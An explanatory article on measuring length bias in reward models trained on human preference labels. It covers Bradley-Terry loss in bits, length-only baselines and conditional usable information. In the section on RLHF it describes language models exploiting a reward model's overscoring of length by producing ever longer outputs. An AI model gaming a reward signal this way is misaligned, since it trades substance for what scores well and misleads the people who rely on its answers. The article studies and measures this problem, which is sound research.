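# Whether reward models learn substance or length bias from human preference data

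## Preference labels, reward models and the question of length

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which should be higher for responses that people like better. Developers use reward models to train chatbots, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model is itself trained on a large set of preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response somebody preferred. People who compare responses often pick the longer one. If a reward model learns little besides this preference, it gives longer responses higher scores, and a chatbot trained on those scores becomes wordy.

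*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) includes two answers from a language model, before and after RLHF, to a multiple-choice question about what a strong magnet will separate: clear glass from green glass, paper cups from plastic cups, iron nails from aluminium nails, or sand from salt. The short answer wrongly chooses the paper and plastic cups. The long answer correctly chooses the nails, then continues for well over a hundred words, explaining why a magnet fails on the other mixtures and adding that magnetic separation is useful for sorting materials in general.

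Suppose a rater picks the long answer. The label records only that choice, so nobody can tell from it whether the rater was swayed by the right answer, the explanations, or the impression of effort that a full paragraph gives. A short answer naming the nails might have won just as easily. The same model also answered a question about why adults don't roll out of bed, first with one sentence about muscle memory and later with a paragraph that added discomfort, safety, personal choice and medical conditions. If a rater preferred that paragraph, the label would look the same.

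### How a comparison becomes a score

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected preference data. Paid crowdworkers chatted with a language model, saw two candidate responses at each turn, chose the more helpful and honest one, and could indicate how strongly they preferred it. The researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference and treated the rest as binary choices of equal weight. The researchers didn't expect workers to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. On a sample of pairs, the researchers' own choices matched the workers' only about 63% of the time.

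The labels are relative as well as noisy. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the "chosen" response is often not correct. The annotator only preferred it to the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, $r(x,y)$, for prompt $x$ and response $y$. To fit it, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons that turns two scores into a probability:

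$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. If response A scores 1.8 and response B scores 0.6, the gap is 1.2. Since $e^{-1.2}$ is about 0.30, the probability that a person prefers A is about 1/(1 + 0.30), or 0.77.

Training then adjusts the network to make the log loss small, averaged over all pairs. Writing $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the loss on a single pair is

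$$-\log P(y_c \text{ preferred to } y_r \mid x)$$

The loss is near zero when the model gives the human's choice a probability near one, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero.

This formula doesn't include the reason for a choice, so the network can lower the loss by rewarding any property of the text that tends to go with winning. Length is an easy one to pick up. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, call this a shortcut because the reward model comes to treat longer responses as better, although the extra length may not add helpful information.

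Once trained, the reward model scores new responses from the language model. A reinforcement learning algorithm then shifts the language model towards responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. If the reward model scores a feature too highly, the language model produces more of it. The best-known example is outputs growing longer during this training.

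### Log loss and entropy in bits

The measurements in later sections come in bits, which means that the logarithm in the log loss has base 2. (Training code normally uses natural logarithms; dividing by 0.693 converts the result.)

A coin shows how the unit works. Before each toss a forecaster states a probability for heads, and pays the log loss on whatever comes up. For a fair coin the best forecast is one half, and the loss is $-\log_2 0.5 = 1$ bit every time. That best achievable average loss is the coin's entropy. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has a lower one:

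$$-0.9 \log_2 0.9 - 0.1 \log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

If a bent coin lands heads 90% of the time, a forecaster gets the lowest average log loss by giving heads a probability of 0.9. One who ignores the bend and says 0.5 has a log loss of one bit per toss. One who says 0.99 averages 0.68 bits, because the rare tails add so much loss. Log loss distinguishes the forecasters who say 0.9 and 0.99, but accuracy doesn't, because both bet on heads every time.

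If the dataset lists the two responses in random order, the label "A won" is like a fair coin flip and starts at one bit of entropy. A predictor with useful information about the pair brings the loss below one bit. The figures below are for a predictor that is equally confident about every pair and well calibrated.

| Share of labels predicted correctly | Log loss (bits) | Saving over a coin flip (bits) |
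|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 60% | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 70% | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.53 |

A predictor that gets 60% right, a real advantage on data this noisy, saves only 0.03 bits, so small savings in later sections are not necessarily negligible. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) uses this saving to measure how easy a dataset is for a given family of models.

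In the example with a score gap of 1.2, the loss is 0.38 bits if the person preferred A and 2.11 bits if the person preferred B.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who worry about length in preference data may be asking one of three questions. The first is whether the labels hold any information beyond length, which can be answered from the dataset alone. The second is whether a trained reward model uses that information, and the answer depends on the particular model and how it was trained. The third is whether people are right to prefer longer responses, which requires a standard of quality from outside the labels.

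A hypothetical set of 100 preference pairs shows how much the answers can differ. In each pair, one response is correct and the other is wrong, and one has 150 words while the other has 50. The raters always pick the correct response and ignore length. The correct response happens to be the longer one in 80 pairs.

Someone who sees only the word counts can guess that the longer response was preferred and be right 80% of the time, for a loss of 0.72 bits per label. If they can also read the text and check the answers, they predict every label correctly and the loss falls to zero. The text therefore provides 0.72 bits per label beyond length, which is most of the original one bit, so the labels do contain information about correctness.

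A reward model trained on these pairs might learn only to count words. If it gives each response 0.01386 points per word, the longer response always leads by 1.386 points, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a probability of 0.80. Its loss is 0.72 bits. It ignores everything except length, so it prefers the wrong response in all 20 pairs where the short one is correct. Accuracy alone would not reveal this problem, because the model would still score a healthy-looking 80% on new pairs of the same kind. Stanford reports 72.8% for its own 3-billion-parameter preference model, tested on real data.

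The raters in this case have also done nothing wrong. None of them cares about length, but they choose the longer response four times out of five, so a statistic would make it look as if they prefer longer responses.

The third question remains open for human judges, and the literature gives different answers. Singhal and colleagues allow that length may be legitimate to optimise, since a longer answer may be more informative. Lambert suggests that longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who judge them quickly. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes human preference judgments as systematically confounded by length. These views can all be true of different prompts, since a request for a full recipe deserves a longer answer than a request for a boiling point.

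### What counts as length bias

From here on, "substance" means whatever makes a response better for its prompt, such as correctness, relevance or detail that the reader needs. "Verbosity" means words that add no substance. In the magnet answer, the explanation of why salt and sand won't separate is arguably substance, while the remark about sorting materials in general is verbosity, at least for someone choosing from four options. The distinction depends on the prompt, and reasonable people will disagree about it.

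Length bias is a reward model's tendency to score a longer response higher than its substance warrants. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) defines it similarly, as high scores for long responses regardless of how helpful they are. *BiasReducer* (2026) lists a preference for needless detail or repetition as a separate bias from a preference for length itself. Nobody in this literature needs a reward model to be indifferent to length everywhere. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) want length to make no difference when the correctness of the answer stays the same, so that wordiness alone never leads a reward model to prefer a wrong answer. They say explicitly that they are not aiming for global neutrality. They also found the opposite error in several recent reward models, which mark correct answers down for being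 wordy.

Length bias is hard to observe directly because someone has to decide what the substance warrants. Length correlation and length effect are easier to measure. Length correlation is the observed association between reward and length across a set of responses. Length effect is the change in reward when someone changes a response's length and keeps everything else as fixed as possible.

The invented pairs show why the correlation between score and length cannot be used as a measure of length's effect on the score. Suppose an ideal reward model gives one point for a correct answer, none for a wrong one, and ignores length. Its scores over the 200 responses still correlate with length at 0.6, only because correct answers are usually the long ones here. Adding filler to any of those responses does not change its score, so the length effect is zero. The word counter's scores have a correlation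 of 1 with length, and every added word raises them.

Bai and colleagues report that their preference models (their name for reward models) strongly favoured a long, fluent, subtly wrong account of US presidential elections over a two-sentence reply that admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. Length bias may explain this, but the long reply also looks informative, while the short one, though honest, gives no information about the elections. The researchers also wrote the long reply themselves, so it probably differed from anything in the training data. Isolating the effect of length would require padding the short reply or cutting the long one, then scoring them again.

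### The two datasets

Most of the measurements of information in preference labels that follow come from two public collections, and their labels arose in quite different ways.

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains about 385,000 pairs from 18 question-and-answer communities on Reddit, from cooking to legal advice. Each pair consists of a post and two comments replying to it, and Reddit users' votes determine which comment is labelled as preferred. Older comments collect more votes because they are visible for longer, so Stanford kept a pair only if the later comment had the higher score. (One line of the dataset's documentation reverses this order, and *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) repeats the error.) According to the documentation, the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one. Users can also see the scores, so a comment that is already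 ahead attracts more votes, and the label may not match what the same users would have chosen independently.

Anthropic's helpfulness data comes from the crowdworker comparisons described above. Language models, mostly with 52 billion parameters, generated the responses, and each label is one worker's choice at one turn of a conversation. Bai and colleagues gathered the data in three batches. The base batch has 44,000 comparisons of responses from a model that had not yet gone through RLHF. The second has 52,000 comparisons involving responses that an early preference model had picked as the best of several samples, typically 16. The third has 22,000 comparisons of responses from models that the team retrained roughly every week. The choice of batch matters for a study of length, because if the early preference model already scored long responses higher, it also affected which responses the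 workers saw in the second batch. Zhang and colleagues used the base batch, where no preference model had filtered the responses.

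## Predicting the label from length alone

The first step in testing preference labels is to measure how well length alone predicts them. A length-only baseline predicts the label using only the lengths of responses A and B. The baseline needs to be good, because anything length could have predicted but the baseline missed will later look like a contribution from the text.

### What to count

Length can be measured in words, tokens or characters. Word count is probably closest to what a reader notices. Developers usually limit or penalise length in tokens, the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes, but two models may split the same answer into different numbers of tokens. Character counts don't depend on any model, though a long web address can inflate them. In ordinary English prose the three counts rise and fall together, so the choice rarely matters much. It matters more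 for code or multilingual data, where a researcher can try all three and keep the one that best predicts the label on held-out pairs.

A worse mistake is to count text that isn't part of the response. Anthropic's public files store each pair as two whole conversations that are identical up to the last reply. Suppose a 100-word reply and a 50-word reply both follow the same 400 words of dialogue. Counting everything still gives the right difference, 50 words, but it gives a ratio of 500 to 450 instead of 100 to 50.

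### How often the longer response wins

The simplest baseline always picks the longer response. It needs no fitting, and anyone can compare its accuracy across datasets. Singhal and colleagues applied it to three:

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Pairs | Longer response preferred | Saving (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | Human raters | 19,600 | 55.7% | 0.009 |
| Stack Exchange (technical questions) | Users' upvotes | 100,000 | 59.6% | 0.027 |
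| RLCD (dialogue) | Generated automatically | 40,000 | 63.1% | 0.050 |

The last column converts accuracy to bits. A longer response that wins with probability $p$ is like the bent coin, so the saving is one bit minus the entropy $H(p)$:

$$1 - H(p) = 1 + p \log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

For RLCD, $H(0.631)$ is about 0.950 bits, a reduction of 0.050 from the maximum of 1. Near one half, the reduction is roughly $2.9\,(p - 0.5)^2$, so it grows with the square of the advantage over a coin flip. RLCD's advantage is 2.3 times WebGPT's (13.1 points against 5.7), but its reduction in bits is more than five times as large.

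All three savings are small, and the largest doesn't reflect readers' tastes, because no person compared the RLCD responses. A language model wrote both responses, and its prompts for the rejected one included requests to be unhelpful. The 63.1% therefore reflects a model's tendency to write less when told to be unhelpful.

A higher rate can be just as hard to interpret when people do the judging. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compares rubrics with preference judgments as ways to assess quality. It uses outputs generated to differ in quality, and the better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. Human judges chose the better output 66.9% of the time. Always picking the longer output would therefore match about 67% of their choices, and knowing which output is longer reduces uncertainty about each choice by 0.08 bits, but the judges may have been responding entirely to quality.

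### Published figures that are not win rates

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, measured response lengths in Anthropic's data. The chosen responses average 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, with medians of 739 and 716. The average gap is 2.87 words. These counts probably include the shared dialogue, since the paper's sample rows show whole conversations on both sides. If so, the shared text doesn't change the 16-character difference, but it makes the difference look proportionally smaller than it is.

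Those averages can't be converted to bits, because a mean gap of 16 characters could come from preferred responses being slightly longer in most pairs or much longer in a few, and the longer response would win at quite different rates in the two cases. Oprea and Bâra found that most differences were close to zero and a few were large. Their 160,800 training pairs also include Anthropic's harmlessness data, where a brief refusal may be the better reply, so the averages don't describe the helpfulness comparisons alone.

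Two other figures look more like win rates: 57.1% for Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, and 57.7% for PRISM, a collection of rated conversations on values and controversial topics. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites them as estimates of how far human labels favour longer answers. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) obtained them without counting words, as part of an attempt in *Inverse Constitutional AI* to summarise preference datasets as short lists of written principles.

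The researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, propose principles that might explain the choices in 1,000 pairs, then hand-picked the ones that looked like biases. One was to select the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". GPT-4o-mini applied this principle to 5,115 Chatbot Arena pairs and 7,490 PRISM pairs. It could answer that the principle wasn't relevant, but it voted on about 97% of the pairs in each dataset. Its votes matched the human labels 57.1% of the time on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM. On 648 pairs from a third dataset, AlpacaEval, they matched only 52.2% of the time.

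"Overly lengthy" is a judgment about quality as well as size, so these rates only roughly approximate those for length alone. For example, a related principle selects the response that "contains redundant information". GPT-4o-mini found it relevant to about 13% of Chatbot Arena pairs, and people had preferred the redundant response in only 39.7% of those.

The rate also depends on who does the labelling. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) had an AI model mark the more verbose response in 10,000 pairs, then compared its choices with the labels that experts and non-experts had given the same pairs. They measured agreement as $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the share of matching choices, multiplied by the share of pairs on which both the model and the raters made a choice. Agreement was 0.30 and 0.32 for two sets of expert labels and 0.37 for each of two sets of non-expert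 labels. Where both the model and the raters made a choice, experts therefore chose the more verbose response in at least 65% of pairs, and non-experts in at least 68%.

### Using the size of the difference

Always picking the longer response treats a lead of two words like a lead of two hundred. A logistic curve can treat them differently. If $d$ is the length of A minus the length of B, the curve is

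$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-bd}}$$

and fitting means choosing the slope $b$ that gives the lowest log loss. This is the Bradley-Terry formula for a reward model that pays $b$ points per word, like the word counter in the earlier example.

Suppose that in half of a dataset the responses differ by two words and the longer one wins 50% of the time, while in the other half they differ by 100 words and the longer one wins 70% of the time. Always picking the longer response is right 60% of the time, which reduces uncertainty about the label by 0.03 bits. A logistic curve with a slope of 0.0085 per word gives the longer response a probability of 0.504 in the first half and 0.70 in the second. This reduces uncertainty by almost nothing in the first half and by 0.12 bits in the second, for an average of 0.06. The curve's accuracy is still 60%, but it provides twice as much information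 because its probabilities reflect how the longer response's win rate changes with the length difference.

The three savings in the table are therefore what the fixed rule achieves, and a curve fitted to the same pairs might save more. A curve can also fit chance patterns in the sample, so its loss must be measured on held-out pairs. A researcher can check the curve's shape by grouping pairs by length gap and computing the win rate in each group, as *JudgmentBench* does with four groups.

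### Difference, ratio or logarithm

Whether length enters as a difference, a ratio or a logarithm matters for a curve but not for the fixed rule, which depends only on which response is longer. With the raw difference, a curve gives 70 words against 20 the same probability as 550 against 500, although a reader would barely notice the second gap. It also gives probabilities very close to 0 or 1 when the difference is large. At a slope of 0.01 per word, a lead of 100 words gives a probability of 0.73, and a lead of 500 gives 0.99.

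A ratio takes account of proportion, but it is lopsided: swapping the responses turns 2 into 0.5. The logarithm of the ratio fixes this, since swapping them only changes its sign. If it replaces $d$ in the curve, and $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the two lengths, the formula becomes

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{\ell_A^{\,b}}{\ell_A^{\,b} + \ell_B^{\,b}}$$

With $b = 1$, a response twice as long as its rival wins two times in three, whether the lengths are 20 and 40 words or 500 and 1,000. Another option is to divide the difference in length by the combined length. The benchmark Arena-Hard-v2 ranks chatbots by an AI judge's pairwise verdicts. According to *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), it similarly includes a normalised relative-length feature in the Bradley-Terry model that estimates each chatbot's strength.

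The raw difference in length is easiest to explain and suits data where all responses are of similar length. When responses range from one line to several pages, the difference in log length is the better first guess. Comparing log loss on held-out data can show which measure predicts the label better.

### When equal averages hide opposite preferences

Fitting a single curve means assuming that length matters in the same way for every prompt. For example, a dataset might contain 200 pairs, each with one response of 200 words and one of 100. The longer response might win 80 of the 100 pairs where the prompt asks for an explanation, while the shorter one wins 80 of the 100 where the prompt asks for a quick fact.

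| Prompt type | Average length, chosen | Average length, rejected | Longer response wins | Saving with its own curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 180 words | 120 words | 80% | 0.28 bits |
| Quick fact | 120 words | 180 words | 20% | 0.28 bits |
| All prompts | 150 words | 150 words | 50% | 0.28 bits |

The averages are identical and the longer response wins exactly half the time, so a single curve is flat and saves no bits. Fitting a separate curve to each type saves 0.28 bits per label, and length then predicts four labels out of five. Someone who looked only at the averages would wrongly conclude that length was irrelevant.

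Milder versions occur in real data. In *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025), the chosen and rejected responses have similar lengths on average, but the chosen ones are clearly longer in the pairs built around AI professors. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), an increase of one standard deviation in response length was associated with 5.56 more rating points. That figure rose by 1.68 points in conversations on controversial topics, and by 1.38 for each standard deviation of prompt length. Here the preference changes in strength but not direction, so separate curves would improve prediction less than in the invented case.

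Separate curves for each prompt type need more data, since each has its own slope to estimate, and researchers must choose the types before looking at the results. The baseline is also no longer length-only, because it uses the prompt type as well. But when the responses are in random order, the type alone doesn't predict whether A or B won, so any improvement in prediction still depends on length. It's sensible to report both versions. A compromise is to give a more flexible model both lengths, not just their difference. If requests for quick facts usually draw short answers, the lengths partly indicate the prompt type.

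### How the label leaks into the feature

Preference datasets often store each pair in two columns, one for the chosen response and one for the rejected. If the length difference is computed by subtracting the second column from the first, the chosen response is always A and the correct label is always "A won". A curve with a constant term, which lets it favour A regardless of length, then learns to predict A for every pair, and its loss falls to nearly zero.

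Shuffling the responses afterwards doesn't help if the file keeps the old length difference, chosen minus rejected. Suppose A has 50 words, B has 150, and the stored difference is +100. The chosen response must be the longer one, so B won. The length-only curve can't recover this because its input doesn't include which response is longer, so length wrongly appears useless. A model that also takes the two texts as input can compare their lengths with the stored difference and recover the label in every pair where the lengths differ. The text then appears to add almost a full bit of information about the label.

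The remedy is to randomly order the two responses before computing the length difference, always as A minus B. Swapping the responses should then change a prediction of 0.7 for A to 0.3. A curve without a constant term automatically passes this test. It can also be safely trained on chosen-minus-rejected differences, because reversing a pair flips both the sign of the difference and the label, leaving the loss unchanged.

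### What a weak baseline leaves open

A reduction of 0.009 bits means length predicts the labels poorly. A reward model trained on them may still rely on length, because it is easier to learn than correctness.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, test separately whether a cue predicts the label in a text dataset and whether a classifier relies on that cue. In a dataset of sentence pairs, the word "never" goes with the label "contradiction" at an odds ratio of 2.86, but the odds ratio alone can't show whether a classifier trained on the data relies on the word. When they edited such cues out of the text, they found that the language model BERT depended on several cues for contradiction that RoBERTa, trained on the same data, did not use.

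A dataset with a weaker length baseline can still produce a reward model whose scores correlate more strongly with length. WebGPT has the weakest baseline of the three datasets in the first table, but its reward model's scores had the strongest correlation with length, at 0.72, compared with 0.67 for RLCD and 0.55 for Stack Exchange.

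## Measuring what the text adds once length is known

If a predictor that sees both the text and the lengths of the responses reaches a lower log loss than one that sees only the lengths, the difference measures what the text adds. The size of that difference depends on the predictor used, but the standard definition of information assumes a predictor with unlimited computing power, which doesn't exist.

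### Why mutual information is the wrong measure

Claude Shannon's mutual information is the usual way to express how much one thing reveals about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Here $X$ is a prompt with its two responses, and $Y$ is the label. $H(Y)$ is the label's entropy, which is one bit if the responses are in random order. $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty about the label that remains after making perfect use of $X$.

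It is unrealistic to assume that a reward model makes perfect use of the text. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone who can't break the code. Similarly, if raters preferred one proof because the other had a subtle error on line 40, mutual information would count that error as information in the text, even for a small model that couldn't find it.

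Mutual information is also hard to estimate for text. Counting how often each label occurs with each input doesn't work, because almost every pair of responses occurs only once. Each pair would seem to determine its label, so the text would seem to provide a full bit of information about the label even if the labels were coin flips. Xu and colleagues describe more sophisticated estimators, but their estimates either hit a ceiling or become extremely variable when the true value is large. Those faults matter less for a label that can hold at most one bit, but estimators that don't fit a model still fail on inputs as complex as text.

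### Usable information

Xu and colleagues replace the unlimited reader with a stated set of predictors, which they call a predictive family and write as $\mathcal{V}$. The family might be all logistic curves on the length difference, or all the functions that one language model can compute as its weights vary. Each member $f$ takes an input, or a null input $\varnothing$ that carries no information, and returns a probability for each label. The family's lowest achievable losses without and with the input are

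$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\right], \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs that the data source could produce, and $\inf$ is the lowest value the family can reach or approach. Xu and colleagues call these quantities V-entropies. Usable information, or V-information, is the first minus the second, and its symbol is $I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y)$.

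If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If it contains only linear predictions with normally distributed errors of fixed size, the result is a multiple of $R^2$, the share of variance a regression explains. The arrow shows the direction of prediction, which matters because it may be easy to predict $Y$ from $X$ but hard to predict $X$ from $Y$.

Processing data, such as by decrypting a message or counting words, can increase usable information but can never increase mutual information. A response's text determines its word count, so a reader with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from being told the count. A language model receives text as tokens and may count words badly, so adding the count to its input can lower its loss.

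Any figure for usable information therefore applies only to a particular model family. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* points out that enlarging a family can lower its V-entropies but never raise them. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that the amount of usable information depends on a model's inductive biases, meaning the kinds of pattern it learns most readily, as well as on its capacity. A better model may still extract plenty of information from text that gives a small model almost none.

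### Adding a second input

The quantity needed here is what the text adds for a model that already has the length. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended usable information to cover such cases. They were studying what the layers of a language model encode about grammar, beyond what the identity of each word already gives away. With length $L$ as the known input, their conditional usable information is

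$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y \mid L) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid L) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid L, X)$$

The measured amount that the text adds can't be negative if the model family satisfies optional ignorance, which means that its models can disregard an input. For any prediction a member makes with some input held constant, the family must contain another member that makes the same prediction whatever that input is. A neural network can usually do this by setting the weights on the input to zero, so an unhelpful text need not make its predictions worse.

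Hewitt and colleagues show that the condition can fail when training can't change how a network's first layer mixes its inputs. Suppose that layer adds the length difference to a number computed from the text and passes on only the sum. If a constant replaces the text, later layers can still recover the length difference. With the real text they can't, so the loss may rise when the model receives more information. Fine-tuning all the weights normally avoids this problem.

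### The procedure

An estimate takes four training runs.

1. Put the two responses in random order, and compute the length difference from that order.
2. Divide the pairs into training, validation and test sets. Keep all pairs with the same prompt in the same set. In SHP, for example, one comment can appear in many pairs, and a model that memorised it in training would have an unfair advantage on the test set.
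3. Fine-tune four copies of the same model to predict the label. One gets an empty input, one gets the length, one gets the text (the prompt and both responses), and one gets the text and the length. The length can simply be written out in front of the text.
4. Use the validation set to decide when to stop training and to correct overconfident predictions.
5. For every test pair, record the log loss on the true label under each copy. Average each copy's losses, then subtract.

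Suppose the four losses come out as follows.

| Input | Held-out loss (bits) | Saving over no input (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Length | 0.940 | 0.060 |
| Text | 0.890 | 0.110 |
| Text and length | 0.880 | 0.120 |

The text contains 0.110 bits of information and length contains 0.060. The text adds 0.940 − 0.880 = 0.060 bits beyond length. This equals the figure for length only because of the numbers chosen.

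All four copies should come from the same model family. Comparing a logistic curve on length with a language model on text would mix the effect of the text with that of using a different predictor. The logistic curve is still a useful check. If it beats the language model's length-only copy on the test set, that copy hasn't learned to use length properly, and the figure for what the text adds is probably too high.

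### Why not subtract the separate totals?

The fourth training run is needed because subtracting length's 0.060 bits from the text's 0.110 gives 0.050, not the 0.060 bits that the text adds once length is known. The 0.010-bit gap is the loss for text alone minus the loss for both inputs, which is what length adds for a model that already has the text.

The chain rule of information theory explains the discrepancy. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) uses it to work out what a reward model gains by combining two internal representations of an answer. The total information in two inputs is the same whichever is counted first:

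$$\underbrace{0.060}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{0.060}_{\text{text, given length}} = \underbrace{0.110}_{\text{text}} + \underbrace{0.010}_{\text{length, given text}} = 0.120$$

A reader with unlimited computing power would gain no information from being told the length of a text it already had, because the text determines its length. For that reader, subtracting the information length gives about preferences from the information the text gives would yield the same answer as conditioning on length. A real model counts length poorly, so subtracting understates what the text adds.

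The penalty can make the estimate negative. Suppose a weaker model saves 0.040 bits from the text alone and 0.090 from text and length together. Subtracting length's 0.060 bits from the text's 0.040 gives an estimate of −0.020 bits for what the text adds beyond length, while conditioning on length gives 0.030 bits, the difference between 0.090 and 0.060.

Hewitt and colleagues found that this choice changed a conclusion about the language model RoBERTa. They tested how well each layer predicted words' parts of speech, with the input layer as the baseline. By subtraction, the fifth layer held 0.217 bits more than the baseline and the twelfth only 0.175, which suggested that information about grammar faded in the later layers. When they also gave the predictor the input layer, the fifth layer added 0.225 bits and the twelfth 0.219. Most of the information lost by the twelfth layer was already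 in the input layer.

The conditional figure can also show that two inputs share little of their information about the label. In a collection of tweets labelled for hate speech, *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* reports that 50 potentially offensive words held 0.490 bits of usable information about the labels. The words still added 0.482 bits when the model was already given each tweet's sentiment (positive, negative or neutral), so almost none of their predictive value overlapped with that of sentiment.

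Conditioning on length doesn't remove every preference about length, though. In the earlier invented dataset, people preferred the longer response to requests for an explanation and the shorter one to requests for a quick fact. Length alone saved nothing there, but length and the prompt type together saved 0.28 bits. The conditional formula credits all 0.28 bits to the text, although the text did nothing except indicate which length people wanted. A researcher who wants to exclude such preferences can include the prompt in the baseline:

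$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(\text{responses} \to Y \mid \text{prompt}, L)$$

In the invented dataset this would be zero. It requires a fifth training run, on the prompt and the length without the responses.

### Usable information in a single pair

An average saving of 0.060 bits might come from slightly better predictions on every pair or from much better predictions on a few. Pointwise usable information gives the saving for one pair. Conditional on length, it is

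$$\log_2 p(y \mid L, X) - \log_2 p(y \mid L)$$

where $y$ is the true label and the two probabilities come from the copy with both inputs and the copy with length alone. Averaging this over the test set gives the conditional usable information.

Take two pairs in which the length-only model gives the longer response a probability of 0.70.

| | True label's probability, length only | True label's probability, text and length | Pointwise saving (bits) |
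|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response won | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Shorter response won | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.87 |

In the first pair, length already favored the winner, and adding the text strengthens that prediction. In the second, length favored the loser, and adding the text reverses the prediction, which saves more than four times as many bits. But the most that any text could save is 0.51 bits in the first pair and 1.74 in the second, so sorting pairs by which response won makes a difference in savings likely from the start. These two pairs therefore don't show that the text generally matters more when the shorter response wins. A fairer comparison would sort pairs by something known before the label, such as the size of the length difference.

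A pointwise value can be negative even though the average over the whole distribution can't. If the text lowers the true label's probability from 0.70 to 0.60, the value is −0.22 bits, although the model still predicts the label correctly. Strongly negative values are sometimes due to wrong labels. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* identifies several mislabelled sentences among the ten most negative examples in a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One is "Cynthia chewed.", which the dataset marks as ungrammatical.

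Estimates for individual pairs are less trustworthy for preferences than for easier tasks. In the SNLI dataset, where the text holds more than one bit of information about the label, estimates for sentence pairs had a correlation above 0.85 between training runs with different random seeds. Correlations between different models' estimates of difficulty were also high, above 0.80. For the grammar dataset, which holds less usable information, the correlations between models were only 0.40 to 0.65. Preference labels are also hard to predict, so a ranking of individual pairs may change considerably with the model.

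The average over a subgroup isn't the usable information of that subgroup either, because the model learned from the whole dataset. A model trained only on cooking questions, for example, might make better predictions about cooking. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues warn that after someone filters a dataset by pointwise values, averaging the remaining values doesn't give the new dataset's usable information, so the model has to be trained again.

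### Five tests for length

Zhang and colleagues turned these quantities into a data checklist, a set of pass-or-fail tests for datasets. Five of the tests are useful for studying length. They use the length difference $L$, the original pair $X$, and a version of the pair without a length difference, $X'$, which Zhang and colleagues make by repeating the shorter response until it is as long as the other one. The hat on each $\hat{I}$ marks an estimate, and the tolerance is 0.01 bits.

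| Test | Passes if | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Viability | $\hat{I}_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) > 0.01$ | Can the model learn anything about the label from the text? |
| Applicability | $\hat{I}_{\mathcal{V}}(L \to Y) > 0.01$ | Can it learn anything from length alone? |
| Sufficiency | $\hat{I}_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y \mid L) < 0.01$ | Once it has the length, is the text useless? |
| Exclusivity | $\hat{I}_{\mathcal{V}}(X' \to Y) < 0.01$ | Is the text useless once both responses are equally long? |
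| Necessity | $\hat{I}_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y \mid X') > 0.01$ | Does the original pair reveal anything that the equal-length pair doesn't? |

The full checklist has ten tests because each of these has an opposite that reverses the inequality, such as insufficiency. The data with the four invented losses pass viability and applicability but fail sufficiency. Failing sufficiency is the better result if the labels are meant to reflect more than length.

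Length can be sufficient without being exclusive. Suppose the longer response in every pair is also the more formal one. Tone may then add nothing once length is known, but it still predicts the label after the lengths are made equal.

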